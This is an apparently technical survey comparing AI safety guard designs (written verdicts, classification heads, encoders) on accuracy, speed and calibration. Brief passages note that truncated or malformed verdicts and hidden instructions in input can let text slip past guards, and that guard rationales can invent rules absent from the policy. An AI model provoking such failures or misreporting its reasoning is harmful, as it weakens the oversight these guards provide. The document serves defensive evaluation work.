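| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
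| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guard training | 32.1% |

These figures look low partly because errors accumulate. With five policies and an independent 86% chance of being right on each, a guard would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used or whether the models had seen them in training. The results show that training a model to apply written policies helps, since models of both sizes gained more than 11 points.

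OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk, when the domain is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when explainable labels matter more than speed. Developers can also fine-tune a language model that has already been trained as a safety classifier. After fine-tuning on 20% of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well on that test as an ordinary Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it.

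A classifier can have a changeable policy without writing its verdict as text. Shieldstral's score is equivalent to that of a one-row head, and its flexibility comes from the question in the prompt. A head trained on many policies could work the same way, but it could not explain its decision.

### Rationales

A switch in the prompt makes Nemotron 3.5 write a short line of reasoning before the verdict. Its average F1 on custom policies was 0.85 with or without reasoning, so in these tests the reasoning gave reviewers something to inspect but did not improve the verdicts. Calvi and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over Shieldstral partly to reasoning, but the difference in model size could also explain it.

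Reasoning that comes before the verdict can change it, because the model computes the verdict token from everything it has already written. An explanation that comes afterwards can't change the verdict, but it can be optional. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, a guard from Alibaba that gives its decision in the first token and writes an explanation only on demand.

Reviewers should still check a rationale against the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the supplied policy. Even a rationale that looks accurate may not reflect what caused the verdict.

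### How written verdicts fail

A program has to find the label in the model's output, and sometimes the output contains no label. Llama 2 without guard training produced only malformed answers on ToxicChat, so Inan and colleagues set its score to zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard. The zero reflects a failure to follow the format, and the model might have scored higher if they had compared the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" directly.

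Larger models make this mistake too. In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify the intent of utterances in recorded dialogues and to answer with only a number from 0 to 29. In 16.67% of cases it wrote something else, such as a full sentence or "3: Apologise". Restricting the output to valid labels raised accuracy only from 45.12% to 45.56%, so the formatting errors caused few of the wrong classifications. These errors mainly make answers slower and harder to process.

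With a reasoning guard, the program has to find the verdict at the end of a longer text. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page for a library of guards, describes a wrapper that adds an instruction to the policy so that the reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the reply reaches its length limit before that word, there is no verdict, and the application must either let the text through or block it. Letting it through gives attackers a reason to provoke malformed answers. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that instructions hidden in the input might alter or bypass Llama Guard's judgment.

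The choice of label words can also change the answer. In *SALSA*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the two label tokens.

| Label for "follows" / "does not follow" | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A / B | 91.3% | 94.5% |
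| 0 / 1 | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| Y / N | 85.5% | 95.4% |
| N / Y | 44.7% | 94.0% |

Before fine-tuning, swapping Y and N lowered the model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. The model evidently kept using the ordinary meanings of "yes" and "no" despite the instruction. After fine-tuning, the remaining spread was 1.4 points, or about four of the roughly 300 sentence pairs in the test. Training can therefore repair this failure for a fixed set of labels. A guard that accepts new policies may still receive unfamiliar wording, such as a question where "yes" means the text is harmless. Calvi and colleagues prepared for this by phrasing about 30% of their image questions in reverse, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", and by varying the wording of instructions and the layout of conversations.

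Labels with several tokens cause a different problem. "Book a flight" and "book a hotel" may share their first two tokens, so the first token cannot distinguish them. The probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A program that compares all labels has to score every token of each one, and the product tends to be smaller for longer labels.

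Each additional output token also takes time, because the model must compute the previous one first. With one request at a time, Nemotron 3.5 needs about 17 milliseconds to produce its first token under a custom policy and 33 milliseconds to finish the answer. Reasoning takes longer still. OpenAI limits how often its internal reasoning guard runs by using smaller classifiers to select what it examines. In some cases the guard also runs in the background while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes if the guard finds something unsafe.

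### One token for each label

SALSA avoids both parsing and multi-token labels. Berdichevsky and colleagues assign each class a single token, such as "0" or "1", and explain the assignment in the prompt. They then append a partly completed answer with a placeholder where the label belongs. The model runs once over this text, and a softmax over only the class tokens at the placeholder gives the probabilities, so the prediction is always one of the classes.

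Even without training, SALSA improved accuracy on six of seven tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with letting the same Llama model write an answer and parsing it. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 90.6% on RTE but fell from 77.0% to 76.4% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 94.2% on RTE and 91.7% on MRPC.

Berdichevsky and colleagues also compared SALSA with a linear head on the same base model, and on RTE SALSA learned faster and reached higher accuracy. They used identical training settings for both, although a new head may need a higher learning rate, as HaloGuard's did. SALSA also starts from output weights that already distinguish the label words. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a good starting point helps than that writing the verdict as text helps.

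SALSA's loss covers only the class tokens, so unlike Shieldstral's, it doesn't teach the model to avoid other tokens. This is harmless as long as the program always restricts the output, but if a developer later lets the model write freely, it may no longer answer in the expected format.

Koa-decision, from Salesforce, replaces ordinary words with up to 500 reserved tokens that never occur in normal text. The prompt explains what each token means for the current task. During training, Dai and colleagues shuffled the assignment of tokens to labels between examples, so the model had to use the explanations. A deployer can add or merge labels by editing the prompt.

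In a test of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on the 30 dialogue intents, accuracy averaged 61.6% across ten new random assignments of tokens to intents, compared with 62.7% for the original assignment. The model was therefore relying on the explanations and not on memorized tokens. However, the intents were familiar from training, so the experiment tested only new names for known categories.

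On 587 customer requests, the best Koa-decision model chose the right intent 85.5% of the time without training on that dataset. Claude 4.8 Opus, the most accurate of nine general-purpose models, reached 87.7%. Koa-decision took a median of 0.53 seconds per request, and the general-purpose models took 1.9 to 7.5 times as long, but the models also differ in size and hardware. Dai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running Gemma 3 on product reviews with and without their method, which made it 1.3 to 2 times as fast on batches of 2 to 32 texts.

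The conversion can also damage the model. On MTOP, a test of intent classification in six languages, the average accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 78.4% to 68.7%. Dai and colleagues attribute the weak multilingual results to their English-only training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy in English also fell, from 81.1% to 70.6%.

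## Encoder classifiers and accuracy across the three designs

Some encoders now take the list of labels as input along with the text, as guard models that generate their verdicts do. These encoders score every label in one pass and come close to much larger causal models on English safety benchmarks. Such comparisons usually mix several differences, so this section also covers three experiments that hold some of them fixed.

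### How an encoder guard scores labels

GLiGuard is an encoder from Fastino Labs with about 0.3 billion parameters. Fastino Labs built it from DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained Microsoft encoder, and took the input format from GLiNER2, an encoder that extracts whatever kinds of information the user lists. According to *GLiGuard*, the model can judge whether a prompt or response is safe, detect refusals, assign 14 categories of harm and recognize 11 jailbreak strategies.

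For the message "Kill the lights", the input starts with a task marker and the task name, "prompt safety classification". The labels "safe" and "unsafe" come next, each preceded by a label marker. Further tasks follow in the same format, then a separator and the message.

The encoder computes a hidden state for every position, including the label markers. The hidden state at the marker in front of "unsafe" can depend on the message, the other labels and the task name. This layout would fail in a causal model, because the hidden state at a label marker that comes before the message cannot depend on the message.

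A small network with two layers then turns the hidden state h of each label marker into a logit:

s = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As with an ordinary head, the logits go through a softmax if only one label can be right. If several labels can apply, as with harm categories, the logits go through a sigmoid, and GLiGuard assigns every label whose score reaches 0.5.

An ordinary classification head has a separate row of weights for each label. GLiGuard uses the same W₁ and W₂ for all labels, so the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" differ only because the hidden states at their markers differ. A deployer can therefore leave out a task or category by deleting it from the input. To prepare the model for this, its developers shuffled the labels during training, dropped each label with 15% probability, and removed whole tasks with 5% probability. They did not test categories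 that were absent from training, so it is unclear whether GLiGuard can follow a new policy the way Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard can.

GLiGuard flags a text if the safety task labels it "unsafe" or the category task finds any harm. This rule raised the average F1 on prompts to 87.7, from 87.0 with the safety task alone. The effect varied a lot between tests. F1 rose from 93.4 to 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, but fell from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation data. The developers picked the rule with the best average on the same benchmarks they report, which slightly inflates the result.

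### Scores against larger guards

*GLiGuard* compares the model with six guards that generate their verdicts as text and have 23 to 90 times as many parameters. The table gives average F1 over five sets of prompts and four sets of responses.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
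| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

WildGuard is the most informative comparison because GLiGuard's training examples come from WildGuardTrain, the dataset that WildGuard's developers made for their own guard. GPT-4.1 added labels for harm categories and jailbreak strategies. Trained on largely the same examples, GLiGuard did about as well as WildGuard on average, though it is an encoder less than a twentieth of the size. ShieldGemma's low scores also suggest that training data and the choice of policy matter more than size among these guards.

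The encoder GLiGuard's second place in the response average depends on one test, SafeRLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. GLiGuard scored 84.5 on it, and the next best guard scored 70.5. On the other three tests, GLiGuard averaged 82.1, against 88.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 88.5 for WildGuard. One of these is XSTest, which consists mostly of harmless responses to prompts that only sound dangerous. GLiGuard scored 74.3 on it and WildGuard 94.7. The competitors' scores are identical to those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with controversial texts counted as unsafe, and apparently come from there. A difference in test setup could therefore explain part of GLiGuard's lead on SafeRLHF.

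Some benchmark labels are also wrong, so a guard that scores one point higher than another may only be matching more of the annotators' mistakes. *GLiGuard* lists test prompts labeled "unsafe", including "Are you doing well today?", a fragment of a longer conversation. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an early version of their guard. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to policy disagreements, with some errors in both groups.

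Another family of encoder guards did worse against large causal models. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes three models of 145 to 209 million parameters that also build on GLiNER2. The paper abbreviates the name to GLiGuard too, but the two projects are separate. These models classify harm and also mark personal data such as names and addresses. The best of them averaged 76.9 on five tests, while Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 86.4.

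The best encoder nearly matched YuFeng-XGuard on simple English prompts but scored much lower elsewhere. On StrongReject, a set of strongly harmful requests, the encoder scored 99.7 and YuFeng-XGuard 100. On multilingual responses, the scores were 58.9 and 79.2. Minko and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' fixed context windows and to the fact that they do not generate text. The second explanation is doubtful, since YuFeng-XGuard gives its decision in its first token. Its much larger backbone and different training data are at least as likely to be the cause. For deployment, Minko and colleagues propose a cascade in which the encoder handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger guard.

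### Where the speed comes from

Fastino Labs measured how long each guard takes for a single text on an A100, an older data-centre chip from Nvidia.

| Guard | What it writes | 64-token text | 1,024-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | Nothing | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | One token | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 billion | Severity and category | 421 ms | 454 ms |
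| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | Severity and category | 426 ms | 486 ms |

GLiGuard is up to 16.6 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen. Most of the difference comes from the length of Qwen3Guard-Gen's answer. Making the input text 16 times as long adds only 14% to Qwen3Guard-Gen's time, so it must spend nearly all of that time generating the answer. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard-Gen, but it generates a single token and takes only 3.3 to 4.3 times as long as GLiGuard.

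Minko and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. Their fastest encoder took 19 milliseconds per request, compared with 51 for YuFeng-XGuard and 744 for WildGuard. YuFeng-XGuard was almost 15 times as fast as WildGuard, even though it is the larger of the two causal models. A developer can therefore remove much of the latency by keeping a causal model and making it answer with one token or a classification head.

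The software also affects speed. Fastino Labs ran the causal models with the standard generation function of Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient but slow. Nemotron 3.5 takes 33 milliseconds in its developers' own setup, less than a tenth of the time in the table for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, although the hardware and the answers may differ.

For a busy service, the number of texts processed per second matters more than the time taken for one. In batches of 16 texts of 256 tokens each, GLiGuard processed 253 texts per second, ShieldGemma 19.6 and the larger Qwen3Guard-Gen 19, which makes the encoder about 13 times as fast as either. The gap is smaller for a single short text because most of the chip is idle, so a larger model's extra computation adds little time. Once the chip is busy, each extra parameter adds time. Lenin and colleagues found that HaloGuard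 2.0 took 22.2 milliseconds to score the next token of one response and 23.7 milliseconds to do it for 64 responses at once, so most of the capacity was idle when it scored only one.

One row of the throughput test looks wrong. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen processed about 2.3 texts per second at every batch size, while the 8-billion-parameter version went from 2.5 to 19 as the batch size increased. A smaller model of the same design should not be slower, so something other than the model probably limited its speed.

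Encoders save further time when a deployer needs several judgments. GLiGuard scores all its categories in one pass, whereas ShieldGemma needs a separate pass for each. One of the models from Minko and colleagues encodes the labels separately from the text, so a deployer with a fixed policy can compute the label vectors once and store them. Separate encoding did not clearly reduce accuracy. That model averaged 74.3, and a version that processes text and labels together averaged 73.8.

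### Encoders and causal models with the same training

Comparing these guards does not isolate the effect of the encoder design, because their backbones differ in size, age and pretraining data. Weller and colleagues removed those differences in Ettin, their set of paired encoders and causal models.

They compared the pairs on MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They also continued the training of each finished model with the opposite objective. A causal model lost its mask and learned to fill in hidden words, and an encoder learned to predict the next word. These are the accuracies in percent:

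| Parameters | Encoder | Causal model | Causal model retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

At equal size, the encoder scored 1.9 to 3.6 points higher. Weller and colleagues stress that the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter causal model, 91.3 to 89.9. That comparison favours the encoder, because they only had enough computing power to train the 1-billion-parameter models on about 667 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for the smaller ones. In a fairer comparison, with equal amounts of training, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter causal model scored 88.2.

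Continued training on 50 billion tokens (again a third of that for the largest models) did not close the gap. This was about five times as much training as in LLM2Vec, an earlier method for turning causal models into encoders. At 400 million parameters, the converted causal model scored 87.6, slightly worse than before the continued training.

Most of the encoders' advantage on MNLI seems to come from what they learned in their original pretraining. The last column of the table shows encoders retrained as causal models. These have a causal mask, yet at every size they beat both the ordinary causal models and the causal models retrained as encoders. If the mask during classification were the main problem, they should have done worse than the causal models retrained as encoders, which can use the whole text. Removing the mask from an existing causal model is therefore unlikely to recover the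 advantage.

Results may differ on other tasks. When Weller and colleagues tested how well the models find relevant documents for a search query, continued training nearly closed the gap at 1 billion parameters. The encoder scored 43.35, the causal model 41.70 and the converted causal model 43.24. A study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found an advantage in starting with next-word prediction and then switching to predicting hidden words. Weller and colleagues think the findings disagree because that study trained on only 100 billion tokens. Next-word prediction gives a training signal at every position, so models learn faster from little data.

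The largest Ettin models have 1 billion parameters. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion would beat the causal models with 7 billion or more that lead some rankings, but they did not train one. The Ettin results support choosing the encoder when the two models are similar in size, and perhaps when the causal model is two or three times as large, but developers usually choose between a small encoder and a causal model 20 times its size.

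### All three designs on patents

Yousefiramandi and Cooney, who work at Clarivate, a company that sells patent data, compared all three designs on the same task. Their models had to fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so they stored the causal models' original weights with 4 bits each and trained LoRA matrices on top.

The experiments used two small collections of patents. The first is private and has 2,252 patents on networked data storage, each in one of five classes. The second comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and covers vision technology, such as bionic eyes and smart glasses. A WIPO patent can belong to several of 14 categories. The test sets have 400 and 533 documents, respectively.

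| Model and design | Trained parameters | F1, storage | F1, WIPO | Storage patents per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, head | 12.2 million | 0.860 | 0.785 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, text verdict | 97.3 million | 0.828 | 0.805 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B, head | 21.0 million | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B, text verdict | 167.8 million | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.2 |
| PatentBERT, encoder | 346 million | 0.854 | 0.801 | 35.5 |
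| ModernBERT-base, encoder | 149 million | 0.852 | 0.806 | 93.5 |

From these results, Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that when each document has one label, a head with far fewer trained parameters "matches or exceeds" the encoders and the written verdicts. They found written verdicts competitive on WIPO only with more than 100 million trained parameters.

Training only a small number of parameters saves memory during training but does little to reduce the computation needed to use the classifier, because every document still passes through all 3.2 billion parameters of the Llama model. Although all of its weights were trained, ModernBERT-base processed about 50 times as many patents per second. On Llama, using the classification head was only slightly faster than generating a written verdict, because patents are long and these answers are short, so most of the time goes into processing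 the document.

The best head was barely more accurate than the encoders. It scored 0.860 on storage patents and PatentBERT scored 0.854, a difference of two or three documents out of 400. With so few documents, a score of 0.86 has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney used McNemar's test to compare a head with a written verdict. The test uses only the documents that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, and calculates how often chance would split them at least this unevenly. The p-values were 0.24 for storage patents and 0.51 for WIPO, both far above the usual limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals for the head's advantage, −1.0 to +5.0 points on storage patents and −0.3 to +4.7 on WIPO, are compatible with a useful advantage and with none.

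Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the head was on a Llama model and the written verdicts came from two versions of Mistral. The main comparison used five base models. On storage patents, the head with the smaller LoRA matrices beat the written verdict for three of them. On WIPO, the written verdict won for all five, though once by only 0.001. A further test on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, also had no consistent winner, and every score was between 0.91 and 0.93 apart from one failed run.

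### Failed runs and conflicting scores

The heads were less reliable to train. In the significance test, all four written-verdict runs converged on each dataset, but with a head, three of four converged on storage patents and only one of four on WIPO. Yousefiramandi and Cooney count a run as failed if its F1 is below 0.5, leave failed runs out of the averages, and advise training each model at least six times. Developers can follow this advice because failed runs are easy to spot. But the averages cover only the runs that worked, and the extra training offsets some of the savings from training fewer parameters.

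The WIPO scores are also inconsistent. For the same head on the same Llama model, Yousefiramandi and Cooney report 0.785 in their main comparison, 0.858 in the significance test, and an average of 0.866 over four runs in a test of different token positions. They explain that the 0.858 comes from a separate training run. The first score is seven to eight points below the other two, a gap larger than most of the differences between the designs. It places the head behind both encoders in the table, whereas 0.858 would place it well ahead of them. They also report no failed runs for this setup in the position test, although three of four failed in the significance test.

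The paper discusses electrical engineering and chemistry as individual WIPO categories, but neither is in its list of 14 vision-related categories, which is another sign of mixed-up data. Until someone repeats the experiment, the WIPO results cannot be used to rank the three designs.

### Where the head takes its input

The test of token positions used the 3.2-billion-parameter Llama model with a head.

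| Input to the head | F1, storage | F1, WIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Largest value of each number over all tokens | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| New trainable token in front of the text | 0.301 | 0.000 |

The last token and the average did about equally well. Yousefiramandi and Cooney think the new token collapsed because it started untrained and could not pick up enough information while the base weights stayed frozen. A simpler explanation is that the causal mask keeps a token at the front from attending to the text, so every document gets the same answer.

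The scores fit that explanation well. With five somewhat uneven classes, always choosing the same one could easily yield an F1 of about 0.30. On WIPO, the classifier assigns a category only if its probability exceeds 0.5. If no category covers more than half of the documents, a classifier that has learned only how common each category is will never assign one, and its F1 will be zero. More training would not have helped. The result is therefore evidence against classifying from this position in a causal model, not against using a special classification token in an encoder.

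### How the answer format changes the result

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also trained Mistral 7B to write its answers in three formats, with one run for each.

| Answer format | F1, storage | F1, WIPO |
|---|---|---|
| A letter for each class | 0.753 | 0.262 |
| The full name of the class | 0.785 | 0.277 |
| A list in JSON, a common data format | 0.850 | 0.838 |

On WIPO, changing the format raised F1 from 0.262 to 0.838. The model often wrote only one letter, or a list that the parser could not process, and every unreadable answer counted as wrong. Much of the difference therefore reflects how well the parser handled the format, and the low scores may understate the model's ability. In deployment, unreadable answers are just as useless unless someone notices the problem and fixes the parser. A classification head avoids this problem because it always returns one number per category.

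A large model prompted without fine-tuning did worse than most of the trained classifiers. With five examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 0.823 on storage patents and 0.752 on WIPO. When asked to reason before answering, it scored lower than it did with no examples. More recent models may do better.

### Passing the accuracy on to an encoder

Since the Llama classifier was accurate but slow, Yousefiramandi and Cooney used it to train a small encoder. This is called distillation. The student, here ModernBERT-base, learns from the correct labels and also from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every class. The loss is

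L = α · T² · KL(p, q) + (1 − α) · CE

where p and q are the probabilities of teacher and student, KL measures how far apart they are, and CE is the ordinary cross-entropy with the correct label. The temperature T divides all logits before the softmax in p and q. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, whereas the value in this study, T = 4, gives 73% and 27%. The student thus gets more information about the classes that the teacher considered less likely. The weight α was 0.7.

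The student scored 0.845 on storage patents and 0.851 on WIPO, compared with 0.873 and 0.858 for its teacher. The loss on storage patents is 2.8 points, although the paper's text gives the loss as no more than 1.5. In return, the student runs as fast as an ordinary encoder.

It is unclear whether distillation improved the student, ModernBERT-base. On storage patents, the model scored 0.852 when trained directly on the labels, slightly more than after distillation. On WIPO, it scored 0.806 without distillation and 0.851 with it, but the 0.806 comes from the main comparison, in which the teacher's own setup scored only 0.785. The difference may therefore have the same unknown cause as the other conflicting WIPO scores.

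### Heads and written verdicts at equal size

Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner comparison of two designs. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its verdict and Qwen3Guard-Stream uses classification heads, but both come in the same three backbone sizes and share much of their training data. Lenin and colleagues averaged the published English F1 scores over seven prompt sets and six response sets, counting controversial texts as unsafe.

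| Parameters | Prompts, text verdict | Prompts, head | Responses, text verdict | Responses, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 84.7 | 81.32 | 78.82 |
| 4 billion | 85.6 | 86.2 | 83.57 | 80.98 |
| 8 billion | 86.2 | 86.7 | 83.57 | 80.43 |

The two designs score about the same on prompts, but the heads score 2.5 to 3.1 points lower on responses. In the averages from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which use whichever treatment of controversial texts gives the better result on each test, the heads score 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on prompts and 1.9 to 2.8 points lower on responses.

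The response scores do not compare the readouts fairly, because the streaming version has to classify a response before it is complete and cannot withdraw a flag. If a response quotes a fraudulent email in full and then explains how to recognize it as fraud, Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the whole response, including the explanation, while Qwen3Guard-Stream may already have flagged it during the quotation. The head scores a prompt only at its end, and the gap nearly disappears on prompts, which suggests that early decisions cause most of the gap on responses.

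Results in other languages complicate this. On a set of prompts in about 40 languages, the smallest streaming model scored roughly ten points lower than the same-size model that writes its verdict, even though the streaming model could use the whole prompt. The gap was only 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.3 at 8 billion. The two versions also learned from different labels, since the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard-Gen to help locate the first harmful token for the streaming version. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not include a direct test, which would score finished responses using only the head's output at the last token.

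Results for HaloGuard 2.0 suggest that a streaming head can be just as accurate. With 0.8 billion parameters, it averaged 83.6 on the same six sets of responses, as high as the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen, but its errors are distributed very differently. It scored 81.7 on SafeRLHF, where the best competitor scored 70.5, but missed 30% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest. Lenin and colleagues also chose its two thresholds using the benchmarks. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the average was still 83.3. This check doesn't address the second set of training data, which they had built partly from the guard's errors on all six benchmarks.

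## Whether the stated confidence can be trusted

Verdicts that a guard gives with 95% confidence may be right 95% of the time or much less often. Developers need to know which before they let a guard block messages on its own, or build a cascade in which a small guard passes its uncertain cases to a larger one. Most guards that researchers have tested are overconfident, and neither classification heads nor written verdicts reliably avoid the problem.

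### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Liu and colleagues write this as

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1, where ŷ is the predicted label, y the correct label and p̂ the confidence. With two labels, the confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so it is never below 50%. A guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.1 is predicting "safe" with 90% confidence.

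Few predictions in a test set have a confidence of exactly 80%, so researchers group similar confidences into bins. The most common measure, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

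Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes ten predictions:

| Bin | Confidences | Average | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 | 0.96 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.225, or 22.5%. This guard is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom row. These errors partly cancel, so its average confidence of 0.835 exceeds its accuracy of 0.70 by only 0.135. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports this signed gap next to the ECE because the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

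Small bins make the ECE noisy. In a bin of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average gap of about 2.4 points between confidence and accuracy by chance. Overconfidence alone cannot raise the ECE above the guard's error rate, because a guard that is certain of every verdict overstates its accuracy by that amount. A higher ECE therefore means that some verdicts are underconfident.

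A guard can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 10% of messages are unsafe, a guard that calls every message safe with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches nothing. Conversely, a guard that gives every harmful message an unsafe score of 0.52 and every harmless one 0.51 ranks them perfectly, and a threshold between the two scores would separate them without error, though neither score is a sensible probability. Good ranking is therefore enough for a deployer who can tune one threshold on labeled examples. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example to weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed threat.

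The Brier score and the log loss measure calibration and ranking together. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability of "unsafe" and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one. The log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in training, computed on test data. For a single unsafe message, they work out as follows:

| Probability given to "unsafe" | Squared error | Log loss |
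|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

Log loss is far more sensitive than squared error to wrong predictions made with near certainty, because squared error cannot exceed 1 and log loss has no upper limit.

### Nine guards in 2024

Liu and colleagues used twelve datasets to test nine guards that write their verdicts, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. The table gives the average ECE for five of these guards over seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. The last two guards classify only responses.

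| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% |

WildGuard did best on prompts and MD-Judge on responses, but both exceed 10%, which Liu and colleagues describe as poor. On the prompts of WildGuard's own test set, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%. A cascade that sent only verdicts below 90% confidence to its larger model would therefore rarely use that model. MD-Judge and Nvidia's two Aegis guards did not show this general overconfidence.

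A classifier's "safe" verdicts can be much less reliable than its "unsafe" ones. On the same prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the 754 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the 971 safe ones. Its "unsafe" verdicts were therefore correct about 93% of the time, but its "safe" verdicts only about 67%.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data. Differences between the guard's policy and the datasets' policies probably explain some of this gap. If a guard correctly flags text under its own policy but the dataset's policy allows that text, a confident verdict counts as overconfident. The mix of labels also affects ECE. SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flagged everything with complete certainty would get an ECE of zero there.

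On another set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%, so a high F1 does not guarantee good calibration. Calibration on responses also varied depending on which chatbot wrote them.

Llama Guard 3's ECE of 14.5% on ToxicChat is hard to reconcile with its published error rates, which imply that it misclassified only about 10.7% of the prompts. Overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE higher than the error rate. Either many of its correct verdicts were underconfident, or the two figures come from slightly different calculations.

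### Newer guards

*Safety Reconstructed* repeated the evaluation in September 2026 with newer guards, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. It also introduced LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting the label. The table shows averages over seven datasets.

| Guard | Parameters | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
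| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 5 billion | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
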